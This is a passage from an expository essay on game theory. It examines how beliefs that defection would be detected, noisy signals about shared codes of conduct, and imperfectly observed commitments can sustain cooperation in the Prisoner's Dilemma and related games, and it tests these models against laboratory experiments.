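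The formal model does not distinguish the two readings, because the closest-state function specifies what would happen but not why. However, a player in the model is certain of her own strategy, so the model does not itself capture evidential reasoning. If she is going to cooperate, she assigns probability 0 to defecting, and the probability that the other player cooperates given that she defects is undefined. Conditional probabilities therefore suit a player who has not yet decided. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* develops a theory of this kind, in which players treat their own and others' choices as probabilistically linked and maximise their payoff conditional on what they choose.

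### Does the model permit too much?

The model allows all four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it predicts nothing about that game. This is because players may believe almost anything about how others would react. The row player could even believe that the column player would reward defection and punish cooperation. She could also believe that he would react to each of her actions with a different hostile response. Suppose she can take 1 for certain or choose between two gambles. Each gamble pays 3 or 0 depending on what he does, and exactly one of them pays 3. She could toss a coin between the gambles and average 1.5 whatever he does. The model still allows her to take the 1 if she believes that he would respond to whichever gamble she chose by making it pay 0. The coin toss does not rule this out because the theorem compares only unrandomised strategies.

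Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, asks whether it can be rational to believe "if I cooperate he will cooperate, and if I defect he will defect". He points out that if a rational choice is the best one given a person's beliefs, then a radio preacher's followers who sold their homes because they believed the world would end in May 2011 chose rationally. Anyone who objects to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma must therefore object to the belief behind it. The usual objection is that players choose simultaneously, without knowing each other's choices, so a player who considers defecting should not change her belief about what the other is doing. Stalnaker takes this view, although the closest-state function derives from his work.

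Bonanno is not convinced that rationality requires this independence. Theorists readily allow a third player to believe that two others act independently but will probably act alike, for instance because they went to the same business school. He argues that if a common cause can justify that belief, it might also justify a player's belief about herself and her opponent, which may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the third player is only forecasting. A player who is choosing can ask what she would gain by departing from what the school taught her, and their shared schooling gives her no reason to think that her opponent would depart from it too. A leak does give her such a reason, which makes the belief much easier to defend.

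The theorem allows far too much behaviour to be useful as a prediction, but it shows how little rationality alone rules out. Any narrower conclusion must be based on how the players are actually connected.

Salcedo takes this approach, asking which reactions could arise merely from the order in which people act and what they learn along the way, without contracts, repeated play or side payments. In his example, two prisoners hire a lawyer who visits them in random order. He advises each prisoner to confess if the other has already confessed and to stay silent otherwise, and he tells them nothing else. A prisoner advised to stay silent doesn't know whether she is first or second. In the running game, silence is worth 2 to her. If she confesses, there is a one-half chance that she is first, in which case the other prisoner learns of it and confesses too, and she gets 0. Otherwise he has already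 stayed silent, and she gets 3. Confessing therefore averages 1.5, so both stay silent.

The lawyer in effect gives each prisoner a detection probability of 1/2. He could let one go first more often, as long as the other goes first at least a third of the time. But he cannot make detection certain for both, because only the one who acts first can face a reaction. Mutual cooperation therefore requires c to be no more than half of b. Salcedo proves that no other arrangement within his restrictions can do better. He also excludes signals about what a player intends, so his players reveal only what they have already done. He regards such signals as a form of commitment, since others can detect a plan only if the player sticks to it for a while before acting.

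At the opposite extreme, Fourny assumes perfect prediction, meaning that players are rational and predict each other correctly, and would still do so whatever any of them chose. An outcome that gives a player less than she could guarantee herself is then impossible, because she would have foreseen it and chosen differently. Fourny's procedure removes such outcomes, which may make others impossible in turn. In the running game, it first removes the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates. Cooperating then guarantees a player 2, so the procedure also removes mutual defection, leaving only mutual cooperation. In any game, the procedure leaves at most one outcome. If it leaves one, no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In symmetric games, the procedure agrees with Hofstadter's superrationality.

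The table lists the outcomes each theory allows when b is 3 and no player randomises, first at the usual cost and then at a higher one.

| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque players** | Both defect | Both defect |
| **Halpern and Pass, strategies known** | Both cooperate, or both defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| **Salcedo** | Both cooperate, or both defect | Both defect |
| **Fourny** | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

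Fourny observes that players only need to believe in perfect prediction, and he does not claim that it exists. He adds that someone who sincerely believes others can foresee her choices is less likely to betray anyone. This belief is stronger than thinking that others would notice a defection. Fear of a leak gives players no reason to cooperate when both expect defection from the start. Fourny's players also believe that if they cooperated, the other would have foreseen it and cooperated too, which eliminates mutual defection. The prediction doesn't have to be perfect to have this effect. On the evidential reading, a player has reason to cooperate if she thinks the probability that the other's choice will match hers is above 2/3, however pessimistic she was about him before she began to deliberate.

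## Detection beliefs and cooperation in laboratory games

Halpern and Pass let players believe almost anything about how others would react to a change of strategy, so their model permits every outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Capraro and Halpern replace these unrestricted beliefs with two numbers so they can compare the model with experiments. They wanted to explain why many people cooperate in games they play once, with an anonymous stranger, when defecting would earn them more money.

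In their model, a player of type (α, β, C) intends to cooperate (C). She believes that if she switched to defecting, each of the other players would independently notice with probability α, and that anyone who noticed would defect. She expects anyone who did not notice to cooperate with probability β. She therefore believes that switching lowers each other player's probability of cooperating from β to (1 − α)β.

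In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives the earlier condition for cooperating, αβb ≥ c. In the running game, a player with β = 0.6 needs an α of at least 0.56 to meet it.

To extend the model from one player to a population, Capraro and Halpern assume that every range of values for α and β occurs among people with some positive probability. More people then cooperate when b rises or c falls, which agrees with the experiments. For example, Capraro, Jordan and Rand observed cooperation close to 80 per cent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma where b was ten times c. This assumption determines only the direction of the change. If α and β were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, 30 per cent of players would cooperate in the running game and 67 per cent when b is ten times c.

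### Three other dilemmas

In the Traveler's Dilemma, an airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage, and each traveller claims an amount between L and H. If the claims are equal, the airline pays each traveller that amount. If not, it pays both the lower claim, plus a bonus for the traveller who made it and minus an equal penalty for the other. Cooperating means claiming H, but each traveller wants to claim slightly less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim L.

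A translucent player has two tempting alternatives. She can claim L, which protects her from the penalty. Or she can claim H − 1, which earns almost the full amount plus the bonus if the other traveller claims H, but leaves her paying the penalty if he notices and drops to L. Writing B for the bonus, she claims H when both of these conditions hold:

B ≤ β(H − L)/(1 − αβ)

(1 − 2α)B ≤ 1 + α(H − L − 1).

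Capraro and Halpern print the second limit on B as (H − L − 1)/(1 − 2α), but this does not follow from the payoffs in their proof and would wrongly let some opaque players claim H.

When claims can range from $2 to $100 and β is 0.6, a player with α = 0.2 claims $100 if the bonus is at most $34. The limit is about $13 for a player with α = 0.1 and $1 for an opaque player. This fits Capra and colleagues' 1999 finding that cooperation falls as the bonus rises. The model also predicts more cooperation when the gap between L and H is wider, something Capraro and Halpern believed nobody had tested.

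In the Public Goods game, each of N players has a dollar and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. Every dollar in the pool pays ρ dollars to each player, where ρ is less than 1 but Nρ is more than 1. A contributor loses 1 − ρ on each dollar, although the group as a whole gains. Contributing everything is the best choice when

αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ.

The left-hand side is what she expects to lose if others notice her switch and stop contributing. It grows with the size of the group, because she might lose more people's contributions, while the cost of contributing stays the same. With ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, α must be at least 0.56 in a group of four but only 0.19 in a group of ten. Experimenters have found that people contribute more in larger groups and when ρ is higher.

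This explanation of the group-size effect assumes that α stays the same as the group grows. People may well feel less conspicuous in a larger group, and if α fell in proportion to 1/(N − 1), group size would make no difference. The model also assumes that players expect the others to contribute everything or nothing, but Capraro and Halpern note that many people contribute half. They think a weaker assumption would give similar results.

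In Bertrand competition, N firms sell the same product and each sets a price between a floor L and a ceiling H. The firm with the lowest price makes the sale and earns that price, and firms that tie share the sale equally. Cooperating means charging H, which earns H/N if every rival does the same and nothing otherwise. A firm can instead undercut its rivals by charging H − 1, which pays only if they all stay at H, or charge L, which guarantees at least a share of the sale.

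Experiments have found less cooperation when there are more firms and when the price floor is higher. With H = 100, α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the model predicts that a firm will charge 100 in a market of up to seven firms if the floor is 2, but only up to four if the floor is 10. A single low price takes the whole market, so a cooperating firm earns nothing unless all the others cooperate too, and the probability of that, β^(N−1), shrinks with every additional firm. In the Public Goods game, by contrast, a defector withholds only his own contribution.

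More rivals also make undercutting riskier, since any of them might notice. With a floor of 2 and α = 0.45, a firm would undercut one rival but keep its price at 100 against two. Capraro and Halpern say their assumption about the population is enough to produce all the observed regularities. The prediction is clear for large numbers of firms, but for the comparison between two and three firms it depends on how common each belief is.

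### Visibility among anonymous players

Players in these experiments usually sit at computers and do not know whom they are playing, so they cannot look for signs of guilt in an opponent's face. The true probability of detection is zero, and a player who fully accepted this would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Capraro and Halpern reply that people bring their beliefs from everyday life, where others often notice a change of plan. David Rand and colleagues had already argued that people use strategies in the laboratory that serve them well outside it. Capraro and Halpern extend this argument to beliefs, but concede that these beliefs are arguably inappropriate in the laboratory.

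People tend to overestimate how well others can read them. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998), in *The illusion of transparency*, found that liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and that people thought their disgust was more obvious than it was. They suggest that people start from their own experience of a feeling and don't adjust enough for others not sharing it. In one of the studies, an audience tried to identify the liar among five people. The psychology blog You Are Not So Smart (2010) reports that the audience caught only a quarter of the liars, though half thought they had been caught. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found a similar illusion among negotiators trying to hide their preferences.

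But the liars and negotiators gave other people something to observe. An anonymous player in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives the other player no clues before both have chosen, so a tendency to overestimate how much real clues reveal might not lead players to believe they will be detected.

An experiment with online strangers comes closer to the laboratory games. Participants wrote four true statements about themselves and one lie, then estimated the chance that a partner who read the statements would pick out the lie. Shah and LaForest reported that people gave higher estimates after reading some facts about the partner. Metskas (2022), in *Report #3*, repeated the study with 475 people and found no such effect. The average estimate was 33 per cent whether or not participants knew anything about the partner. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

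Someone who thought the partner had about a 16 per cent chance of seeing through the lie, and would otherwise guess, would give an estimate of 33 per cent. If people held the same belief about a planned defection, α would be too low for cooperation in the running game, which requires at least 1/3 even from a player who is certain that the other will cooperate. When b is ten times c, the same α would be high enough for players whose β is above about 0.62. These figures probably overstate how detectable people think a planned defection is, since the partner in the lying task had the lie to read. Individual estimates also varied widely around the average. Among participants who knew nothing about their partner, more than a quarter gave exactly 20 per cent, the estimate expected from someone who thought the partner could only guess.

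Jawer, Nielsen and Weizsäcker (2024), in *Attempting to detect a lie*, measured beliefs in an anonymous game with money at stake. A sender learned which of two payoff tables applied and told a receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then chose an option and won if it matched the true table, while the sender won if it did not. The experimenters also paid the 251 participants for accurate estimates of each other's behaviour. On average, senders thought the receiver would follow the message with probability 0.50, but 66 per cent of receivers followed it. Senders therefore expected more suspicion than they met, which is consistent with the illusion of transparency. But a sender with no idea what the receiver would do would also answer 0.50. The senders' choices support Capraro and Halpern more clearly, because those who expected the receiver to trust them lied far more often. Fear of an unfavourable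 reaction can evidently keep people honest even when they are anonymous.

*Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game* reports that participants tend to become more selfish as researchers offer stronger anonymity. This suggests that people feel less visible when promised anonymity, rather than carrying their everyday beliefs into the laboratory unchanged. They may still feel somewhat observed under the strongest forms of anonymity, but nobody knows how much.

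Capraro and Halpern also cite experiments in which people gave more in Public Goods games, or dropped less litter, after seeing pictures of watching eyes. They suggest that the eyes made people feel more transparent. *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (Northover and colleagues, 2017) has since combined the results of many such experiments and found no overall effect on generosity. Even a reliable effect would be hard to interpret, because a picture of eyes suggests a bystander who might disapprove, whereas α concerns an opponent who might defect in return.

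The model also assumes that people start out intending to cooperate, since the condition αβb ≥ c applies only to players with that intention. Capraro and Halpern support this assumption with experiments by Rand and colleagues, in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than people who had to wait. When 21 laboratories repeated one of these experiments in 2017, time pressure made almost no difference to average contributions across all participants. Some people may still intend to cooperate at first, but the time-pressure experiments are no longer strong evidence that most do.

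### Rival explanations

Capraro and Halpern ask whether theories that explain cooperation without any belief in detection account for the same regularities. In McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, people make mistakes but choose higher-paying options more often. Defecting always pays more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the theory predicts cooperation below 50 per cent, whereas Capraro, Jordan and Rand observed 80 per cent.

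Theories of inequity aversion assume that people dislike earning more or less than others. In Fehr and Schmidt's version, everyone contributing to a public good is an equilibrium if each player dislikes being ahead strongly enough. The strength required depends on ρ but not on the number of players, so the theory makes no clear prediction about group size. Bolton and Ockenfels offer a more flexible version that can fit each of the four games separately, but Capraro and Halpern could not find one form that fits all four. People averse to inequity should also burn a dollar rather than give it to a stranger when they get nothing either way. In an experiment by Capraro and others, more than 90 per cent gave the dollar away.

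Charness and Rabin's theory of altruism does as well as translucency on all four games. It assumes that people care about their own payoff, the total payoff and the payoff of whoever is worst off. To separate the two theories, Capraro and Halpern consider a choice in which a person either gains some money while someone else loses the same amount, or loses that amount while the other person gains it. Charness and Rabin's altruists would never strictly prefer to lose the money, but Capraro found that about one person in six did. Translucency can explain this if people think their social group might find out and would approve of the sacrifice. The 2019 version of Capraro and Halpern's paper develops this extension and allows the observer to be God. But the extension adds approval to the player's payoffs, and a theorist with enough freedom to decide what observers approve of could use it to explain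 almost any choice.

An experiment by Shafir and Tversky provides a better test. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, 63 per cent of people defected when they did not know the other player's choice, and 90 per cent defected when they did. Translucency predicts this kind of difference, because once the other player's choice is known and settled, that player can no longer respond to a defection.

These numbers are hard to explain with theories in which people care only about the final payoffs, their own and other people's. If someone prefers to defect whether she learns that the other player cooperated or defected, she should also prefer to defect when she doesn't know. Everyone who cooperates without knowing should therefore cooperate in at least one of the two informed cases. Since 37 per cent cooperated without knowing, cooperation should average at least 18.5 per cent across the two informed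 cases, if they are weighted equally, but it averaged only 10 per cent.

However, the experiment does not establish that people fear detection. Shafir and Tversky attributed the result to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their own reasoning influenced the other player's, although they know it does not. A player who treats her choice as evidence about a similar opponent would also cooperate more before learning what he had done than after. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure α directly in such a game, or change it without changing how similar the players are. Capraro and Halpern call for experiments of this kind.

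### Translucent equilibrium

Experience could change what players believe, so Capraro and Halpern also ask when cooperation could be stable. They define a translucent equilibrium as one in which every player is right about how often the others cooperate, and no player expects to gain by switching, given how she thinks the others would react. Every Nash equilibrium is also a translucent equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma has others in which both players cooperate at least some of the time, which require αβb ≥ c for each player, where β is now the other player's actual rate of cooperation.

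In the running game, if everyone's α is 0.6, any cooperation rate of about 56 per cent or higher can be stable. Suppose the rate is 70 per cent and the game is anonymous, so nobody detects anything. Cooperators then earn 1.1 on average and defectors earn 2.1. A cooperator still cooperates because she thinks defecting would earn her only 0.84.

An anonymous player who cooperates because she believes others might detect a switch to defection is mistaken, but the equilibrium only requires her to be right about what others do, not about how they would respond if she switched. As long as she keeps cooperating, she never discovers the mistake. If she tried defecting a few times against new partners, or compared her earnings with a defector's, she would have reason to lower α, the probability she assigns to detection. Cooperation that rests only on a mistaken belief in detection should therefore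 decline as anonymous players gain experience.

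## Noisy signals about whether the other follows the same rule

Genuine signals would give players a sounder reason to cooperate than mistakenly believing they will be detected, but such signals can also wrongly flag people who meant to cooperate. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999) and *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2015) study players who receive imperfect signals about whether they follow the same rule.

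### Codes of conduct

Block and Levine call such a rule a code of conduct. It specifies what every player should do after each signal that player might receive, so a buyer and a seller can follow the same code even though they do different things. Each player first commits to a code. Each then receives a private signal, whose probability depends on which codes the players chose, and does what their own code prescribes for that signal. Block and Levine call the game self-referential because a player can treat others differently depending on whether they seem to have chosen the same code.

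A rule can refer to itself without being circular because its code contains only instructions such as "cooperate after signal 0 and defect after signal 1". It refers to itself only through the probabilities of the signals. Letting players see each other's strategies in full would create a difficulty. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) points out that the two players' sets of strategies cannot both include every possible way of responding to the other's strategies, because there are always more ways of responding than strategies to respond to. This difficulty does not arise when there are only a few possible signals.

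Levine and Pesendorfer suggest two sources for the signals. A player may have watched the other in earlier dealings, or the other's rule may affect something visible, as when a usually honest person blushes while lying. They justify the commitment by saying that people use the same rule in many situations and think it isn't worth changing for each one. The models thus assume what Gauthier tried to prove, that someone with a cooperative disposition will act on it.

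### The condition with false alarms

A player can follow the rule "cooperate unless the signal flags the other player". The signal flags someone who follows a different rule, such as always defecting, with probability d, the detection rate. It flags someone who follows the same rule with probability f, the false-alarm rate.

When two followers meet, each cooperates with probability 1 − f. A follower therefore pays c and receives b with that probability, and earns (b − c)(1 − f) on average. Someone who always defects receives b whenever the follower's signal fails to flag him, so he earns b(1 − d). Following the rule is at least as good when

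b(d − f) ≥ c(1 − f), or equivalently (d − f)/(1 − f) ≥ c/b.

The left side of the first inequality is the benefit a defector loses because the signal flags him more often than it flags a follower. The right side is the cost he saves by never cooperating. Without false alarms, the condition becomes d ≥ c/b, the same as the earlier threshold for α.

Suppose f is 0.1 in the running game. The detection rate must then be at least 0.4, compared with 1/3 when there are no false alarms, and a follower's average payoff falls from 2 to 1.8. Block and Levine's example has payoffs equivalent to b = 5 and c = 1, and their condition is the same inequality with c/b = 1/5.

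Block and Levine assume that the two players' signals are independent once the codes are fixed, so a player's own signal doesn't help her guess what the other has seen. With f = 0.1, both followers then cooperate 81 per cent of the time and exactly one does so 18 per cent of the time. If their false alarms always coincided, both would cooperate 90 per cent of the time and both would defect the rest. The average payoff is 1.8 in either case, because in this game cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by a fixed amount and raises the other's by a fixed amount, whatever the other does.

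### Which rule spreads by imitation

Since both the cooperative rule and constant defection can be equilibria, Levine and Pesendorfer ask which a population would adopt. In their model, one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders their rule. That player usually switches to the most successful rule in use, occasionally copies someone at random, and much more rarely tries a rule that nobody is using.

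Suppose one rule earns more than any single rival whenever at least half the population follows it and the rest follow the rival. For the rival to take over, someone must first try it, and then about half the population must copy it by chance before it earns more. The reverse change requires fewer people to copy by chance. Levine and Pesendorfer prove that a large population will almost always follow such a rule in the long run.

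If players can tell for certain whether they are using the same rule, the winning rule is to choose the best joint outcome with fellow followers and punish everyone else. In the running game, everyone then cooperates. With noisy signals, the cooperative rule has to earn more than constant defection when each has half the population. A follower earns (b − c)(1 − f) from other followers but loses c(1 − d) on average to defectors, so the condition is

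(b − c)(1 − f) − c(1 − d) > b(1 − d).

With f = 0.1, d must be above 0.55. The table compares this requirement with the one for equilibrium.

| False-alarm rate f | Least d for equilibrium | d must exceed, for imitation to select cooperation | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |

When f is 0.1 and d is 0.5, a population of followers has no reason to defect, but random copying will still eventually lead it to defection. So cooperation may not last even if it is stable once everyone has adopted it.

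Levine and Pesendorfer also show that imitation can lead to a worse outcome than mutual defection. Suppose the running game also has a hostile action that lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and the other's by 3. With f = 0.1 and d = 0.5, imitation selects the rule of doing nothing after a clean signal and attacking after a flag. Attacking helps this rule spread because it hurts followers of the rival rule more than it hurts the attacker. Once everyone follows the rule, every flag is a false alarm, but players still attack after 10 per cent of signals, and each loses 0.4 on average.

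### Small chances of detection in repeated games

If the same players meet several times, the signal can be much weaker. Block and Levine consider a code for players who meet T times and each receive one signal before the first round. A player who receives a clean signal cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. A player who receives a flag defects throughout.

This paragraph assumes for now that there are no false alarms. The best way to cheat is then to cooperate until the last round and defect, which gains the cheater 1 if the other player's signal didn't flag him. If it did, he loses the 2T he would have earned by following the code, and another 1 by cooperating with a defector in the first round. Following the code is therefore better when the detection rate d is at least 1/(2T + 2), for any number of rounds T from 2 up. That threshold is 1/6 for two rounds and less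 than 5 per cent for ten.

With false alarms, this code needs a considerably better signal. If the false-alarm rate f is 0.1, the required detection rate is 0.21 for ten rounds and stays above 0.19 however long the game lasts. Two followers lose nearly all the benefits of cooperation if either receives a false alarm, which happens 19 per cent of the time. A player who secretly ignores her own signal loses those benefits only when the other player's signal flags her. If that happens less than 19 per cent of the time, she does better than an honest follower in a long game. Correlated signals would help. If the two players' signals always agreed, followers would lose the benefits only 10 per cent of the time, and the required detection rate would fall towards 0.1 as the game grew longer.

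Block and Levine's main theorem applies to repeated games with private monitoring, in which each player has only their own, possibly misleading, observations of what the others did. Exact equilibria in such games tend to depend on players being indifferent between actions, and Block and Levine doubt that real people play them. Drew Fudenberg and Levine had shown in 1991 that simpler strategies form approximate equilibria, in which a player could gain only slightly by deviating. Block and Levine prove that weak signals about codes are enough to remove this gain. Choosing a different code must make some other player's suspicious signal more likely by at least a fixed amount, however small. Sufficiently patient players can then get arbitrarily close to the payoffs in Fudenberg and Levine's result, in an equilibrium where every deviation makes the deviator worse off. In the running game, these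 payoffs include every feasible pair in which both players get more than 0, provided each player's observations carry some information about what the other did.

In the proof, players who receive a suspicious signal punish only with a small probability, set by a random device. This avoids the harsh response to false alarms that lowers payoffs under the simpler code. The players punish by switching to another approximate equilibrium that is somewhat worse for the suspect. Because it is an approximate equilibrium, the punishers have little to gain by refusing. The original temptation to deviate is so small that this mild and rare punishment outweighs it. When there are more than two players, the one who received the signal first uses her actions to tell the others whom to punish, and the theorem requires that no single player can block this message.

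### Lies that leak during conversation

Bachi and colleagues consider people who can talk before playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Standard theory predicts that talk will make no difference, since a defector can promise to cooperate as easily as anyone else. In their model, however, the conversation reveals the strategy each player has chosen to the other player with probability d. Otherwise the other player learns nothing. The signal is never false, so no one mistakes an honest player for a liar.

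They study a strategy they call nice. A nice player cooperates with anyone she discovers to be using exactly the same strategy and defects against anyone she discovers to be using a different one. If she learns nothing, she cooperates with some fixed probability. One of their examples adds 1 to every payoff in the running game. If d is at least 1/3, nice players in this game can always cooperate when they learn nothing, so both cooperate for certain.

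Some cooperation is possible even when d is lower. If d is 0.2, a nice player who learns nothing can cooperate half the time. She then cooperates 60 per cent of the time overall and earns 1.2 on average. A defector escapes detection 80 per cent of the time and receives 3 in half of those cases, so he also earns 1.2 and gains nothing by defecting. If signals only flag defectors, however, a detection rate of 0.2 supports no cooperation in a single game, even without false alarms. Talk works better because a player can learn from it that the other is a cooperator, with whom it is safe to cooperate.

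In a related model, *Lies and consequences*, an informed speaker advises a listener with partly similar interests. The listener detects a false claim with some probability, and the speaker may reveal everything truthfully even when that probability is small. But talk might also help when no one can detect lies. In *Communication and cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma games*, Bahel, Ball and Sarangi (2022) assume that players dislike deceiving others, and find that cooperation becomes less frequent as the material gain from lying grows. A leak model also predicts less cooperation when defecting saves more, so that pattern alone can't show which explanation is right.

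A television game provides a little more evidence. Pairs of contestants talked for several minutes and then chose whether to share their winnings or try to take everything. Bachi and colleagues report that 42 per cent of choices were cooperative and that both players cooperated in 21 per cent of games, compared with the 17.6 per cent expected if their choices were unrelated. Independent leaks would not produce this correlation between nice players, so the model can explain it only if both players in a conversation tend to read each other or neither does. But the correlation is weak, and it might also arise if players were merely good at judging whose promises to believe.

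### Near-copies and the source of the signal

All of these models take the accuracy of the signal as given, but a defector has an incentive to make it less accurate. Levine and Pesendorfer consider a rule whose followers can pass as followers of any other rule, and show that introducing it eliminates cooperation in the long run. In *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, Block and Levine consider the case where only some players receive informative signals. They let those players make public announcements, and show that there is an equilibrium in which the players report truthfully.

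Errors may also persist from one observation to the next. Suppose one look at a player has a detection rate of 0.25 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, which is too weak a signal to support cooperation in one round of the running game. Flagging anyone who fails either of two independent looks raises these rates to about 0.44 and 0.10, which is just enough to support it. But if a defector who fools an observer once always fools her again, the second look does not raise the detection rate.

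The models also need a precise boundary between the same rule and a different one. In Bachi and colleagues' model, two nice players who recognise each other will defect if they differ in how often they cooperate after learning nothing. Levine and Pesendorfer find that versions of a rule that differ only in an irrelevant detail can replace one another over time, and that followers of the old and new versions punish each other during the change. A population that imitates its own members will mostly share one version, but two groups that developed similar rules separately would treat each other as defectors. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid a sharp boundary by giving programs a measure of how much they differ.

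A more tolerant signal creates the opposite problem, because it may miss a player who follows the rule almost completely and cheats only occasionally. In the running game with f = 0.1, consider someone who cooperates a tenth less often than a follower. He saves only 0.09 in costs, so a detection rate of 0.13 is enough to deter him. But if his behaviour is so close to the rule that the signal flags him no more often than a follower, he gains by cheating. Others can then copy him, and if his version becomes the standard the signal tests against, someone can cheat slightly more without being noticed. Cooperation could disappear through a series of such small changes, even if the signal would catch most people who defected outright.

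## Commitments that are observed with error

In the models of codes of conduct, a player who receives a signal does what the rule prescribes, even if another action would give a higher payoff. A player without such a rule would first consider what the signal reveals about the other player. Economists found that this reasoning can make even a very accurate signal useless in games where one player moves first and the other sees the move imperfectly.

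### The advantage of moving first

In 1934, Heinrich von Stackelberg showed that a firm competing with one rival can raise its profit by committing to a large output before the rival decides how much to produce. The rival's best response is then to produce less. Thomas Schelling later applied the idea to military conflicts and social life. As Huck and Müller explain in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), Schelling thought such a commitment works only if it is irreversible and the rival reliably learns of it.

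In the standard example, a leader chooses S or C and a follower responds with S or C. S stands for Stackelberg and C for Antoine Augustin Cournot, in whose model firms choose their outputs simultaneously. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower answers S | Follower answers C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader chooses C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader earns 1 more by choosing C than S, and the follower earns 1 more by matching her choice. If he cannot see her choice, she chooses C, he expects this and also chooses C, and both get 4. If he can see it, she chooses S, he matches it, and she gets 5 while he gets 2.

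The leader gives up 1 by choosing S and gains 2 if this changes the follower's answer from C to S. She has the same incentives as a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma with c = 1 and b = 2. Choosing S is worthwhile if it raises the probability that he answers S by at least 1/2.

### Why a small error removes the advantage

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, and the signal is wrong 10 per cent of the time. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) showed that "even a slight amount of noise" eliminates the leader's advantage. The result concerns pure-strategy equilibria, in which nobody randomises. In the example, the only such equilibrium is for both players to choose C, whether the signal is wrong one time in ten or one time in a million.

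To see why, suppose there were an equilibrium in which the leader always chose S. Players in equilibrium are right about each other's strategies, so the follower would be certain that she had chosen S. If he received signal C, he would think it was an error and still answer S. The leader could then switch to C and earn 6, because he would dismiss the accurate signal of her switch. If he is instead certain that she will choose C, he answers C after either signal, and she can do no better than C.

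This argument requires every signal to be possible after every choice. Suppose that choosing S always produces signal S, while choosing C produces signal C with probability d and signal S otherwise. A follower who sees signal C then knows that the leader chose C, and answers C. A leader who switches from S to C expects 4d + 6(1 − d), which is no more than the 5 she gets from S if d is at least 1/2. She can therefore commit to S even if the follower misses half of all deviations.

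The threshold is the same if the follower sees the leader's choice with probability 1/2 and otherwise sees nothing, as with the leaks in Halpern and Pass's lawsuit example. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) reports that in experiments with this kind of observation, leaders gained more as the probability of being seen rose, roughly as theory predicts. So a commitment weakens only gradually as the follower becomes more likely to miss a deviation, but any possibility of a false alarm removes it from the pure-strategy equilibria.

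### An equilibrium in which the leader randomises

Bagwell knew that his example also had equilibria in which players randomise. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, argued that there was no good reason to ignore them. They showed that when the observation error is small, the games Bagwell analysed always have a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation.

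If the signal is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the leader in this equilibrium chooses S with probability 0.9. The follower chooses S after signal S. After signal C, he chooses S with probability 0.375 and C otherwise.

The follower is willing to randomise after signal C because the leader is then equally likely to have chosen C or S. The signal is a correctly reported C with probability 0.1 × 0.9 and a misreported S with probability 0.9 × 0.1, so either response gives him an expected payoff of 2.5. After signal S, he is almost 99 per cent sure that she chose S, so he plays his best response to S.

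Let q be the probability that he answers S after signal C. If the leader chooses S, he answers S with probability 0.9 + 0.1q, and if she chooses C, he does so with probability 0.1 + 0.9q. She is indifferent when

3 + 2(0.9 + 0.1q) = 4 + 2(0.1 + 0.9q),

which gives q = 0.375. Either choice then earns her 4.875, only slightly less than the 5 she gets with perfect observation.

For a general error rate e, Huck and Müller give the leader's probability of choosing S as 1 − e and the follower's q as (1 − 4e)/(2 − 4e).

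| Signal error | Leader chooses S | Follower answers S after signal C | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.99 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.375 | 4.875 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.17 | 4.67 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0 | 4.50 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of this example and found that this equilibrium exists only if the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time. At lower accuracies, choosing S raises the probability that the follower answers S by less than 1/2, even if the follower believes every signal. The leader's payoff then falls abruptly from 4.5 to 4.

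There is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader usually chooses C and earns 4.125 if the error is 10 per cent, so we still need to predict which equilibrium people will play. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how rational players select an equilibrium, and the result was the one in which the leader usually chooses S. However, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite work by Oechssler and Schlag, who found that almost all the evolutionary and learning processes they studied lead both players to choose C. The equilibrium that favours the leader is also fragile, because she must choose C just often enough to keep the follower in doubt, even though she earns the same from either choice.

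### Followers who have some doubt

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object that Bagwell's argument requires the follower to be absolutely certain of the leader's choice without having seen it. In practice, the follower may be unsure whether the leader is rational, or what she wants or believes.

The follower needs only a little doubt about the leader's choice to take the signal seriously. Suppose he initially thinks that the leader will choose C with probability x. With a 10 per cent error rate, signal C is more likely to be right than wrong when 0.9x is greater than 0.1(1 − x), which means that x is above 0.1. In general, he should act on signal C when the probability he initially gave to C exceeds the signal's error rate. If the error rate is one in a million, an initial probability of two in a million is enough.

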